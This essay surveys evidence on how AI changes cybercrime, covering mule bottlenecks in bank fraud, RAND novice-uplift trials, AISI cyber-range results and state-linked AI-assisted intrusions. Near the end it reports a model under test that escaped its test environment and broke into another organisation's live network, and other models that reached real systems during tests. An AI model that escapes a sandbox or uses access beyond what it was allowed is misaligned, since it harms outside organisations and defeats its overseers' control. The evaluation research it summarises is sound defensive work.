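Banks can reverse most transfers when a customer reports a theft, which makes a stolen password hard to turn into money. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) explains that thieves therefore send the money to a money mule, a person who keeps a commission and forwards the rest by an irreversible method. Many mules do not know that they are helping a thief. Suppose a mule receives $100, keeps $10 and sends on $90. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the victim gets the $100 back,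 the mule has lost $90 and the thief still has $90.

A money mule is useful only until the first victims notice the theft, so thieves constantly need new ones. Florêncio and Herley concluded that the bottleneck in online bank fraud was recruiting mules, not stealing passwords. A shortage of mules would explain why stolen credentials sold for only about 5% of the money in the account. It would also mean that a small fall in the number of stolen passwords would not reduce fraud, because thieves already had more than they could use.

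Phishers' choice of targets fits this explanation. The four largest US investment firms together attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks in 2007, while 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal. The investment firms held far more money, but PayPal made payments between strangers easy.

*On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports that the journalist Brian Krebs criticised the conclusion that mules are the real victims. Krebs pointed out that thieves mainly stole banking credentials from small and medium-sized businesses, which had to bear their own losses. This is a good objection to the claim about who loses money, but thieves who rob businesses may need mules just as much.

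AI could help criminals write to potential mules and keep track of them, but it can't replace a real person with a bank account. It may help criminals more by opening other ways to make money. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could find valuable secrets in half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, and made fewer mistakes. A model working without human help also found signs that an executive was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Processing the emails with the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool.

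The experiment shows that AI can find material for extortion cheaply, but it doesn't show that the victims would pay. Ransomware gangs already do without mules at the first step, because victims send them cryptocurrency directly. They still have to persuade the victim to pay, which many of LockBit's affiliates never managed. The shortage of mules is therefore strong evidence about theft from bank accounts and weaker evidence about extortion.

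### When newcomers compete for the same victims

More attackers do not necessarily steal more money in total. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) compared phishing to fishing in waters open to everyone. Each new boat can catch something, but too many boats leave too few fish to breed. Similarly, each phisher takes money that others could have stolen, and victims become more careful afterwards. As total phishing effort increases, the total amount stolen rises, peaks, and then falls.

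Suppose the average phisher earns $100,000 a year, minus $1,000 for every phisher at work. People join as long as they can earn more than their costs plus what they would make in another job.

| Number of phishers | Income of each | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $70,000 | $2.1 million |
| 50 | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
| 60 | $40,000 | $2.4 million |
| 80 | $20,000 | $1.6 million |

Herley told Dark Reading, in *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs". If phishing takes skills that could earn $40,000 elsewhere, people stop joining when there are 60 phishers. If AI then makes phishing easy enough for people who could earn only $20,000 elsewhere, the number of phishers rises to 80, but the total stolen falls by a third.

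Herley and Florêncio estimated that phishers stole about $61 million a year in the United States. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million users gave a password to a phishing site each year, that half of those users had their accounts compromised, and that each compromised user lost $200. Another study had counted 113,000 participants in an underground market. Divided among them, $61 million comes to about $540 each a year. This figure is rough, because the estimate of the total could be wrong by a factor of two or more, by Herley and Florêncio's own account, and not everyone in the market was a phisher.

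Herley and Florêncio argued that phishing continues despite paying badly because stories of easy money keep attracting newcomers, who replace the people who give up. Experienced phishers may also make more money by selling services to these newcomers than by phishing.

The prediction that easier phishing reduces the total amount stolen holds only if the number of phishers has already passed the point where that total peaks. Herley and Florêncio argued that it must have, since nothing prevented people from joining before then. One phisher had bought the necessary software for $60, and a survey found that 66% of people had received phishing emails. But receiving a clumsy email doesn't show that someone would resist a convincing one, so better messages could enlarge the pool of victims.

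The argument is weaker still for break-ins at companies, where lack of skill does keep people out. If only 30 people in the table's example had the skills and AI enabled another 20 to join, each attacker would earn less, but the total stolen would rise from $2.1 million to $2.5 million. Overcrowding would reduce the total only once there were more than 50 attackers.

### Two bottlenecks in series

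Attackers who break into more accounts gain only if they can also get more money out. Suppose 100 attackers each try to break into ten bank accounts a month and succeed with one, so together they get into 100. They depend on mules to empty the accounts, and the mules can handle only a certain number a month. The number of accounts emptied is the smaller of the number the attackers break into and the number the mules can handle.

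Now suppose AI triples the number of attempts and the success rate stays the same, so that attackers get into 300 accounts a month.

| Accounts the mules can handle | Emptied before AI | Emptied with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 300 | Three times as many |
| 150 | 100 | 150 | 50% more |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | None |

When mules are plentiful, labour is the bottleneck and thefts rise in proportion to attempts. When mules can handle only 60 accounts, the extra attempts don't lead to more thefts. If those attempts come from 200 new attackers, 300 people share the proceeds of 60 accounts, and the average attacker earns a third as much as before. In the middle row, labour is the bottleneck until attackers have broken into 150 accounts, after which mules become the bottleneck. A shortage of worthwhile victims would limit thefts in a similar way.

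The evidence suggests that theft from personal bank accounts was closer to the bottom row when Florêncio and Herley studied it. Break-ins at companies are probably closer to one of the upper rows, because they take more skill and because extortion does not depend on mules in the same way. No one has measured where each kind of crime falls in the table, and its position can change when criminals find a new way to get paid.

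Even in the bottom row, AI does harm, because attackers get into three times as many accounts and the owners have to deal with the intrusion whether or not they lose money. Attacks can also do far more damage than they earn. Murphy and Stone cite WannaCry, a program that spread by itself in 2017 and locked hundreds of thousands of computers. It caused more than $4 billion in losses but collected only about $250,000 in ransom. WannaCry is an extreme case, and US investigators attributed it to North Korea, whose motives remain unclear.

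### Organisations that relied on being ignored

Murphy and Stone worry most about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which spend little on security, run old software and install updates slowly. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

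Such neglect may have been a reasonable risk while attacks were unlikely. It is also easy to overlook, even in a large company. The credit agency Equifax had a security team and received a warning about a serious flaw in March 2017, but its staff missed one old application when they installed the fix. Intruders got in that May and stayed until the end of July, taking records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had warned Equifax years earlier about how it managed updates.

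Murphy and Stone predict that AI will expose many more organisations like this, because attackers will need less human work to find and exploit weak systems. They also note that companies tend to raise security spending only after an attack succeeds, so many will probably react too late.

The danger to a small firm also depends on how much work the rest of the attack takes. A $50 break-in could make it worthwhile to target a firm that would pay a ransom of only $1,000, but larger firms remain more attractive if a criminal still has to spend two days negotiating and collecting the money. An agent that could also handle the negotiation would remove much of the protection this work gives small firms.

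Some attackers may not make this calculation. Sanabria expects novices to choose targets more or less at random, often without knowing or caring how much damage they could do. A small firm therefore cannot count on being safe from them just because attacking it would be unprofitable.

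## Does AI turn beginners into capable attackers?

In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast how much AI would help attackers over the next two years. The table shows its ratings, which from lowest to highest are no uplift, minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| Stage | Most capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, political hackers |
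|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and other trickery, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

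The NCSC expected novices to gain most in phishing, because AI could already write convincing messages without the mistakes that often reveal a fake. It described this gain as "from a low base", since a novice who improves a lot may still be much worse than a professional. The NCSC thought it would still take human expertise to move through a network from the first computer an attacker controls to others that hold something valuable, so novices would get into more computers but be unable to go further.

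The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI. In its May 2025 update, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC still expected novices to improve from a low base, mainly through AI tools that skilled criminals would sell them. It judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027.

The rating for moving through a network is now the most out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models did better the more computing power they could use. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off. A novice can pay for more computing power without learning anything, so money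 can partly replace skill.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI also commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools. Some participants were novices, while others had technical backgrounds and in some cases a little security experience.

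The participants tried three attack chains involving network operations, operating system weaknesses, and finding and exploiting software flaws. These were capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text called a flag. The AI group used leading 2025 models as chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

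Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. But most of the estimates for finishing a chain were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

A difference of 18 points can be compatible with chance. Suppose, for example, that 15 of 40 novices finish with AI and 8 of 40 finish without it, a difference of 17.5 points. The usual 95% range for the true effect would run from about −2 to +37 points, so AI might have had no effect or helped a great deal. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it subtracts one uncertain estimate from another.

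The results on the harder chains are clearer. If the chatbots of 2025 had turned beginners into capable attackers, many of the novices with AI should have finished these chains. Counting only finishers could have missed a smaller benefit, because it treats someone who gave up at once the same as someone who nearly succeeded.

Aguirre and colleagues also looked at progress within each chain. AI helped novices most on the first questions. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift. AI seemed to give novices some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every task.

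Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not significant either. They also cover only people who finished, and AI may have affected who finished, so the random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Refusals by the models slowed some participants down.

### Getting one step further

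*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found a similar pattern with smaller tasks. A script kiddie is an attacker who relies on tools written by others. The researchers designed eight tasks that such an attacker might realistically try, divided them into steps, and had experts check that each step was feasible. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet.

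Novices with the AI code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a 95% range of 0.16 to 1.71, and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was not statistically significant. In that analysis, a random attempt with AI code had an estimated 59% chance of beating a random attempt without it, with a range of 46% to 72%, where 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues suggest that eight tasks were too few for a clear result. A modest benefit is likely, but it might not carry over to other tasks.

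An attacker can complete one more step and still not finish the attack. In a hypothetical attack with five steps, a failure at any step ends the attempt.

| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% at every step | 1.4 | 8% |
| 95% at the first step, 60% at the rest | 2.2 | 12% |
| 80% at every step | 2.7 | 33% |
| 95% at every step | 4.3 | 77% |

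Help with the first step alone takes the attacker 0.8 of a step further, close to what Che and colleagues measured, but raises the chance of finishing only from 8% to 12%. That would explain why novices made visible progress in both studies but so few completed RAND's harder chains. The last two rows show that once help extends to every step, a moderate improvement in reliability more than doubles the number of finished attacks.

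Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants gained most. Among people who worked both with and without the AI code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain may be due to chance. If participants were ranked by their unaided attempts, some of those at the bottom did worse than usual on those attempts and would have improved even without the AI code.

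### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave its challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The agent ran on the 4.6 versions of the Sonnet and Opus models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a program hung.

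The human participants had eight hours and models from August 2025, and even those with technical skills mostly failed at the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve all of them. They used models already available to the public, not the restricted Claude Mythos.

This conclusion is an inference because the retest did not include novices. The simple instructions make it plausible, but a researcher recognises a hung program more easily than a beginner. Anthropic has described a similar case with Claude Mythos. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let them run code on someone else's computer, and had a complete exploit by morning. But engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners, and Anthropic chose which case to describe.

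In the retest, one model found progress that a different model had left on a practice system and used it to save time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning to organisations that only partly clean up after a break-in. The reuse may also mean that the reported times and costs are slightly too low. That hardly affects the conclusion, since $100 would still be a trivial price for work that nearly all the human participants failed to complete.

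### Why the agent succeeded where people failed

Someone who uses a chatbot has to understand its advice, carry it out, notice what happened and describe the result. A novice can go wrong at each of these points. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the error messages and tries again.

The retest also used newer models, so RAND's two studies cannot show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from letting them act. A contest at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, helps separate the two. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of its 95 contestants, most of them undergraduates. The contestants had 24 hours to solve 17 new challenges and could consult an assistant that ran on Claude models. The researchers also gave the challenges to four autonomous agents running on the same models.

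The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It took about four hours and cost less than $100. The human teams had access to the same models, so the agent's result was not due to newer models.

The way contestants used the AI may explain what went wrong. In their chat logs, they most often pasted in the whole challenge with a short request to solve it. When the AI suggested a command, they usually ran it and sent back the output, typically within 23 seconds, and they almost never rejected a suggestion. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these contestants were doing little more than passing commands and output between the AI and the computer. On harder challenges, people with little security knowledge often left out essential details and then pursued a mistaken idea for a long time.

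Agents sometimes got stuck in the same way, and they needed a good model to do well. The agent that scored 4,900 points scored only 1,100 with the weakest model. The second-place result was also the best from 12 combinations of agent and model, each of which had up to three attempts at every challenge. With the strongest model, the four agents solved about half the challenges on average. The improvement between RAND's two studies therefore probably came both from better models and from no longer needing a person to pass messages between the model and the computer.

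### What the practice attacks leave out

A capture-the-flag challenge always has a solution, and nobody is trying to stop the player. Real attackers do not know in advance whether a target has a weakness they can use, and a clumsy attempt may alert the people who run the system. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They also note that AI may help defenders, which a test of attackers alone cannot measure.

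NorForge watched criminals use an agent against real targets, and the agent usually failed. These results aren't directly comparable with the retest's, because the agents and targets differed, but they illustrate how much success in an exercise can differ from success in a real attack.

The retest also gave the agent its target and ended when the agent found the flag, so it didn't test choosing a victim or getting paid. An agent that can break into a network would help the LockBit affiliates who never managed to break into one, but it would not necessarily persuade victims to pay.

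These gaps offer less protection to organisations that don't monitor their networks. A small company with old software and no security staff may be much like a practice system. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can already exploit many systems with known vulnerabilities, or will be able to very soon. Novices who only want to cause damage also don't need a way to get paid.

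### A contest that favoured the best teams

Some evidence suggests that AI helps experts more than beginners. Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, compared teams in a 72-hour contest in November 2025. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* covers 1,078 teams that attempted at least one of 36 challenges, including 120 that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 that worked without AI. 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

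| Teams compared | Share of challenges solved, AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed, AI teams relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

The best teams gained the most speed with AI, but AI teams' advantage in challenges solved was smallest at this level. The top human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the top AI team solved 32. Hack The Box concluded that elite teams with AI were much faster but not much more capable.

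Accounts of the weaker teams conflict. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams because they often got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average across all teams that solved challenges, but Hack The Box reports that they were 1.4 times as fast. In all three accounts, the elite AI teams were several times faster.

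Hack The Box's averaging method makes the 3.2 figure look more impressive. The company divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' solve rate for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, although the AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges overall.

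The bigger problem is that the teams chose whether to use AI. Teams that can set up an agent may be more skilled or more motivated, so some of their advantage may not come from AI. The elite comparison also rests on few teams, since 5% of 120 is six. Hack The Box has a commercial interest too, because it uses the report to advise companies to spend more on training. The report's results are therefore weaker evidence of AI's effect than RAND's trial, but they do show that some skilled teams can work very fast with AI.

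### When AI narrows the gap and when it widens it

AI can narrow the gap in success rates between novices and experts while widening the gap in the number of successful attacks. Suppose that without AI, a novice makes two attempts a month and 10% succeed, while an expert makes ten and 80% succeed. With AI, the novice still makes two attempts but 30% succeed, and the expert makes 40, of which 90% succeed. The gap in success rates shrinks from 70 to 60 percentage points, but the gap in successful attacks grows from about 8 to about 35 a month.

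| | Novice's successes per month | Expert's successes per month | Gap in success rate | Expert's successes for each of the novice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.2 | 8 | 70 points | 40 |
| With AI | 0.6 | 36 | 60 points | 60 |

The novice has become more capable, but the expert's lead in total successes has grown. So whether AI narrows the skill gap depends partly on whether we measure what people can do or how much they do.

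A student competition has shown how far AI may narrow the first kind of gap. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of data from picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University runs. Between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2021, 2023 and 2024, compared with nearly half in 2026. The points gap between the first and fiftieth teams fell from 1,500 in 2025 to zero in 2026, because all fifty teams solved every challenge.

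The teams were less equal than the figure of zero implies, because the contest had no harder challenges left to separate them. They still differed in speed. One team finished in under eight hours, but only 18% of those ranked sixth to fiftieth finished within a day. Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most likely cause of the sudden change, though they could not see which participants had used it.

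Whether a user's skill matters depends largely on how much of the task the model can do alone. If it can do everything, as in RAND's retest, a beginner who can start the agent may do as well as an expert. If it can do only part, people who can do the rest themselves gain more. If a skilled user cannot finish the task even with the model, nobody's success rate changes. The same task can move through all three cases as models improve. In 2025, almost no participants could solve RAND's harder challenges, but by April 2026 an agent could solve them with almost no help.

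Experience using AI may make up for a lack of security knowledge. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 64% of participants with little security knowledge but much experience using AI achieved intermediate or high scores. Of those with little of either, 85% solved at most one challenge. The groups were small, and participants rated their own experience. One beginner did well by repeatedly asking the assistant for explanations, and said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

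Users also need to recognise when the model is wrong. In a hacking contest, capturing the flag proves that an attack worked, but reports of software flaws are harder to check. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found that about 30% of its models' flaw reports were false alarms. An expert can discard many of these quickly, while a novice may waste days on them. The network company Cisco got better results by having models make checkable claims and then check them. If agents do this reliably, it will matter less that novices can't judge the results themselves.

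Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' product chief, told Axios that attackers would learn to use the new models faster than defenders had, because they are already experts in attacks. This suggests that experienced attackers will gain more than newcomers while the models still need guidance. Anthropic similarly found that higher-risk attackers stand out for the systems they build around a model to link the stages of an attack. Building such a system takes skill, although ready-made agents increasingly do the same job.

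Ordinary programming offers a much larger sample. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It found clear evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and in 28% to 33% of sessions where the user seemed to have intermediate skill or above. Most of the difference was between novices and people with a working knowledge of the task.

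A background in programming mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. By analogy, a fraudster who can't program but understands how companies pay invoices might gain a lot from an agent, while one who knows neither programming nor invoicing would gain less. The study has no comparison group without AI, so it can't show whether these gaps were wider before AI. An AI model also judged both skill and success from the same transcripts, which could make the link between them look stronger than it is.

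In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues that AI lets people do things they never learned to do, although skilled users still get better results. He worries that this removes a restraint on doing harm. Doctors and engineers could do great harm, but their long training also teaches them professional ethics, which people who get the same abilities from a model never learn. The comparison is weaker for hacking, because many skilled criminals never belonged to a profession with a code of ethics.

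## Does AI raise what the best attackers can do?

An agent that helps a beginner solve RAND's practice attacks adds nothing for people who could already solve them. AI raises what the best attackers can do only if it enables an attack that even the best-funded state teams could not carry out before.

AI would raise what the best attackers can do if it found a new way to break a form of encryption that experts considered safe, or made possible an operation too large for any human team. Zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, are harder to judge. States have found or bought them in web browsers for years, so a model that finds one overnight may only make an existing ability cheaper. Finding a flaw in software that experts have searched for years is better evidence that AI can do more than the best attackers could, although the experts may have looked in the wrong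 places.

Working faster mostly lets attackers carry out more attacks, but a large enough speedup can also make a failing attack succeed. Suppose a company usually notices intruders after three days, and a human team needs five days to reach the company's most valuable data. If an AI agent takes the same steps in one day, the attack succeeds without any new method.

### The AI Security Institute's practice networks

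AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks by itself. The table shows three of them.

| Range | What it simulates | Defences | Successful attempts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step takeover of a small company's network | Weak security, no active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in April, 6 of 10 with a newer version in May |
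| Cooling Tower | A seven-step attack on an industrial control system | No active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview: none in April, 3 of 10 with a newer version in May |
| Zero Energy | A takeover of the research section of a well-secured company network | Automatic protection on the computers, but nobody responding to alarms | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 that ran to the end; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

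AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, though an earlier AISI paper put it at 14. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In Cooling Tower it got stuck among the ordinary office systems, so its failure there said little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version got through, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

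These two ranges are easier than a well-run real network because they lack common security tools and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

Zero Energy is much harder. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The fictional company separates its corporate, management and research systems, encrypts or signs internal traffic, and has a dedicated computer for administrators. Earlier ranges contained a weakness planted for the model to find, but nobody planted one in this range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

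OpenAI's two Astra models solved the UK's hardest cyber test. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

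Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats about features of the test that helped the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, the computers lacked updates from September onwards, and AISI had disabled a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Real companies make such mistakes too, but because of this one, the models did not beat the design exactly as AISI intended.

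Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that a model can break into a reasonably secure network that nobody is monitoring, although all twelve were on the same network and the true success rate could be as low as about 78%. They are weaker evidence that AI raises what the best attackers can do, because skilled human teams also break into secure networks.

Active defenders might have made a difference. In June 2026, before OpenAI released either Astra model, *AgentCyberRange*, from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reported tests of leading AI systems on several realistic networks. The systems found some flaws that the researchers had not planted and altered their malicious files to get past defences. But they missed hidden ways in and struggled with long attacks, and their results varied widely between runs. They also left warning signs when defences were active, and an agent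 that sets off alarms early would be of little use to a spy who needs to stay unnoticed for months.

### Longer tasks and larger operations

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt.

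This method can show models catching up with experts, but it can't show them going much further. AISI expects a person to be able to finish each task, and the longest takes 12 hours. A model that could do something no expert can would get the same perfect score as one that only matched the experts.

AI could surpass human teams sooner by running many attacks at once. At $168 each, $1 million would pay for about 5,950 runs like those on Zero Energy, and someone with enough computing power could start them all on the same day. No government could put 5,950 experts to work on as many separate networks overnight. The highest class of operation RAND describes involves 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion.

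Each of those attacks might be ordinary, but no human team could run them all as one operation. This calculation assumes that real networks would fall as easily as the simulated one, and that defenders wouldn't notice the first few attacks and warn the others. No public case comes close to this scale.

### Flaws in real software

The evidence from real software is stronger in one respect, because nobody designed the software as a test. Besides the zero-days in operating systems and browsers that Anthropic reported in April, Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Many experts have examined this software, and companies pay rewards for reports of flaws in it, so the number suggests that Mythos Preview can find flaws that human researchers could not, at least at this scale.

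Software makers have had to fix flaws at a record rate. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that major companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

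The Linux figure includes many flaws that would be of little use to an attacker, because the kernel's developers treat almost any bug they fix as a vulnerability if it might affect security. It counts fixed flaws whether or not attackers have used them. The surge shows that searching for flaws now takes much less effort, but it doesn't show how many of these flaws the best human teams would have missed.

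A model has also used new flaws in a real break-in. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model under test discovered unknown vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. No criminal or spy directed the attack, and it was unusual. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, but mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords, as Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

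### A new attack on lattice cryptography

The clearest example of a new method comes from mathematics. Lattice cryptography protects information with problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One such problem is finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which can be very hard even when the grid is easy to describe. Cryptographers expect some of these problems to resist even quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption.

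On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results in lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems in quasi-polynomial time. These problems involve structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient.

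Quasi-polynomial time lies between the polynomial time of most practical algorithms and the exponential time that makes codes safe. The table shows a simple example of each for a problem of size n = 1,000.

| Growth | Formula | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n³ | 10⁹ |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log₂ n) | About 10³⁰ |
| Exponential | 2ⁿ | About 10³⁰¹ |

The middle number is far smaller than the last one but still far too large to be feasible. These formulas only illustrate the categories, and how hard a real system is to attack depends on details they leave out.

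In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging encryption keys and for digital signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue moving to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

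This result is new knowledge rather than a faster way to do something familiar. It does not yet let the best attackers do more, because the standards remain unbroken and the algorithm needs a powerful quantum computer. But it shows that a model can contribute original ideas to attacks, so it is no longer safe to assume that AI can only recombine known methods.

### What state-linked groups have done with AI

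The first well-documented case of state-backed hackers using AI involved hardly any new techniques. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. The group relied mostly on ordinary security-testing tools. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

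Anthropic said that Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a speed human hackers could not match. Many of those requests may have achieved little, so their number is a poor measure of what the attackers gained. The new element was how much of a spying campaign a model could run, and this mainly increased the amount of work the attackers could do in a given time.

In June 2026 researchers at the security company Hunt.io found servers used in another campaign by Chinese attackers. The attackers had used Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek to rework existing exploits, think about ways past defences and write phishing pages. Their targets included government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), they got into a Thai government system through SQL injection, which means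 slipping database commands into a form or web address. Security researchers have known about it since the 1990s.

A month later, attackers used a group of AI agents against Taiwan's government. The Israeli company Dream told reporters that the agents mapped 21 systems, cracked 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records in four days, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believed it was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government, but Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents. The ministry also said that the agencies had dealt with the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). Experts suspected China, but neither Dream nor the ministry confirmed this. Whether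 or not the attack was fully automated, mapping systems and cracking passwords are old methods.

Attackers can use AI to write new malware without changing how they break in. In August 2026 the security company Bitdefender described SilkParasite, a spying campaign against governments in Central Asia that it linked to China. The attackers used AI while developing their malware, and five of the strains were previously unknown. But they got in by emailing malicious Office documents (Greig, 2026, *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware*). New malware has some value to a skilled group because it can get past defences that look for known files, but such a group could also have written it without AI.

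The best-defended targets so far were in the United States. US officials suspect that hackers tied to China used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks, to break into systems at several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, December 5, 2026). *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) also lists the Department of Agriculture among the agencies.

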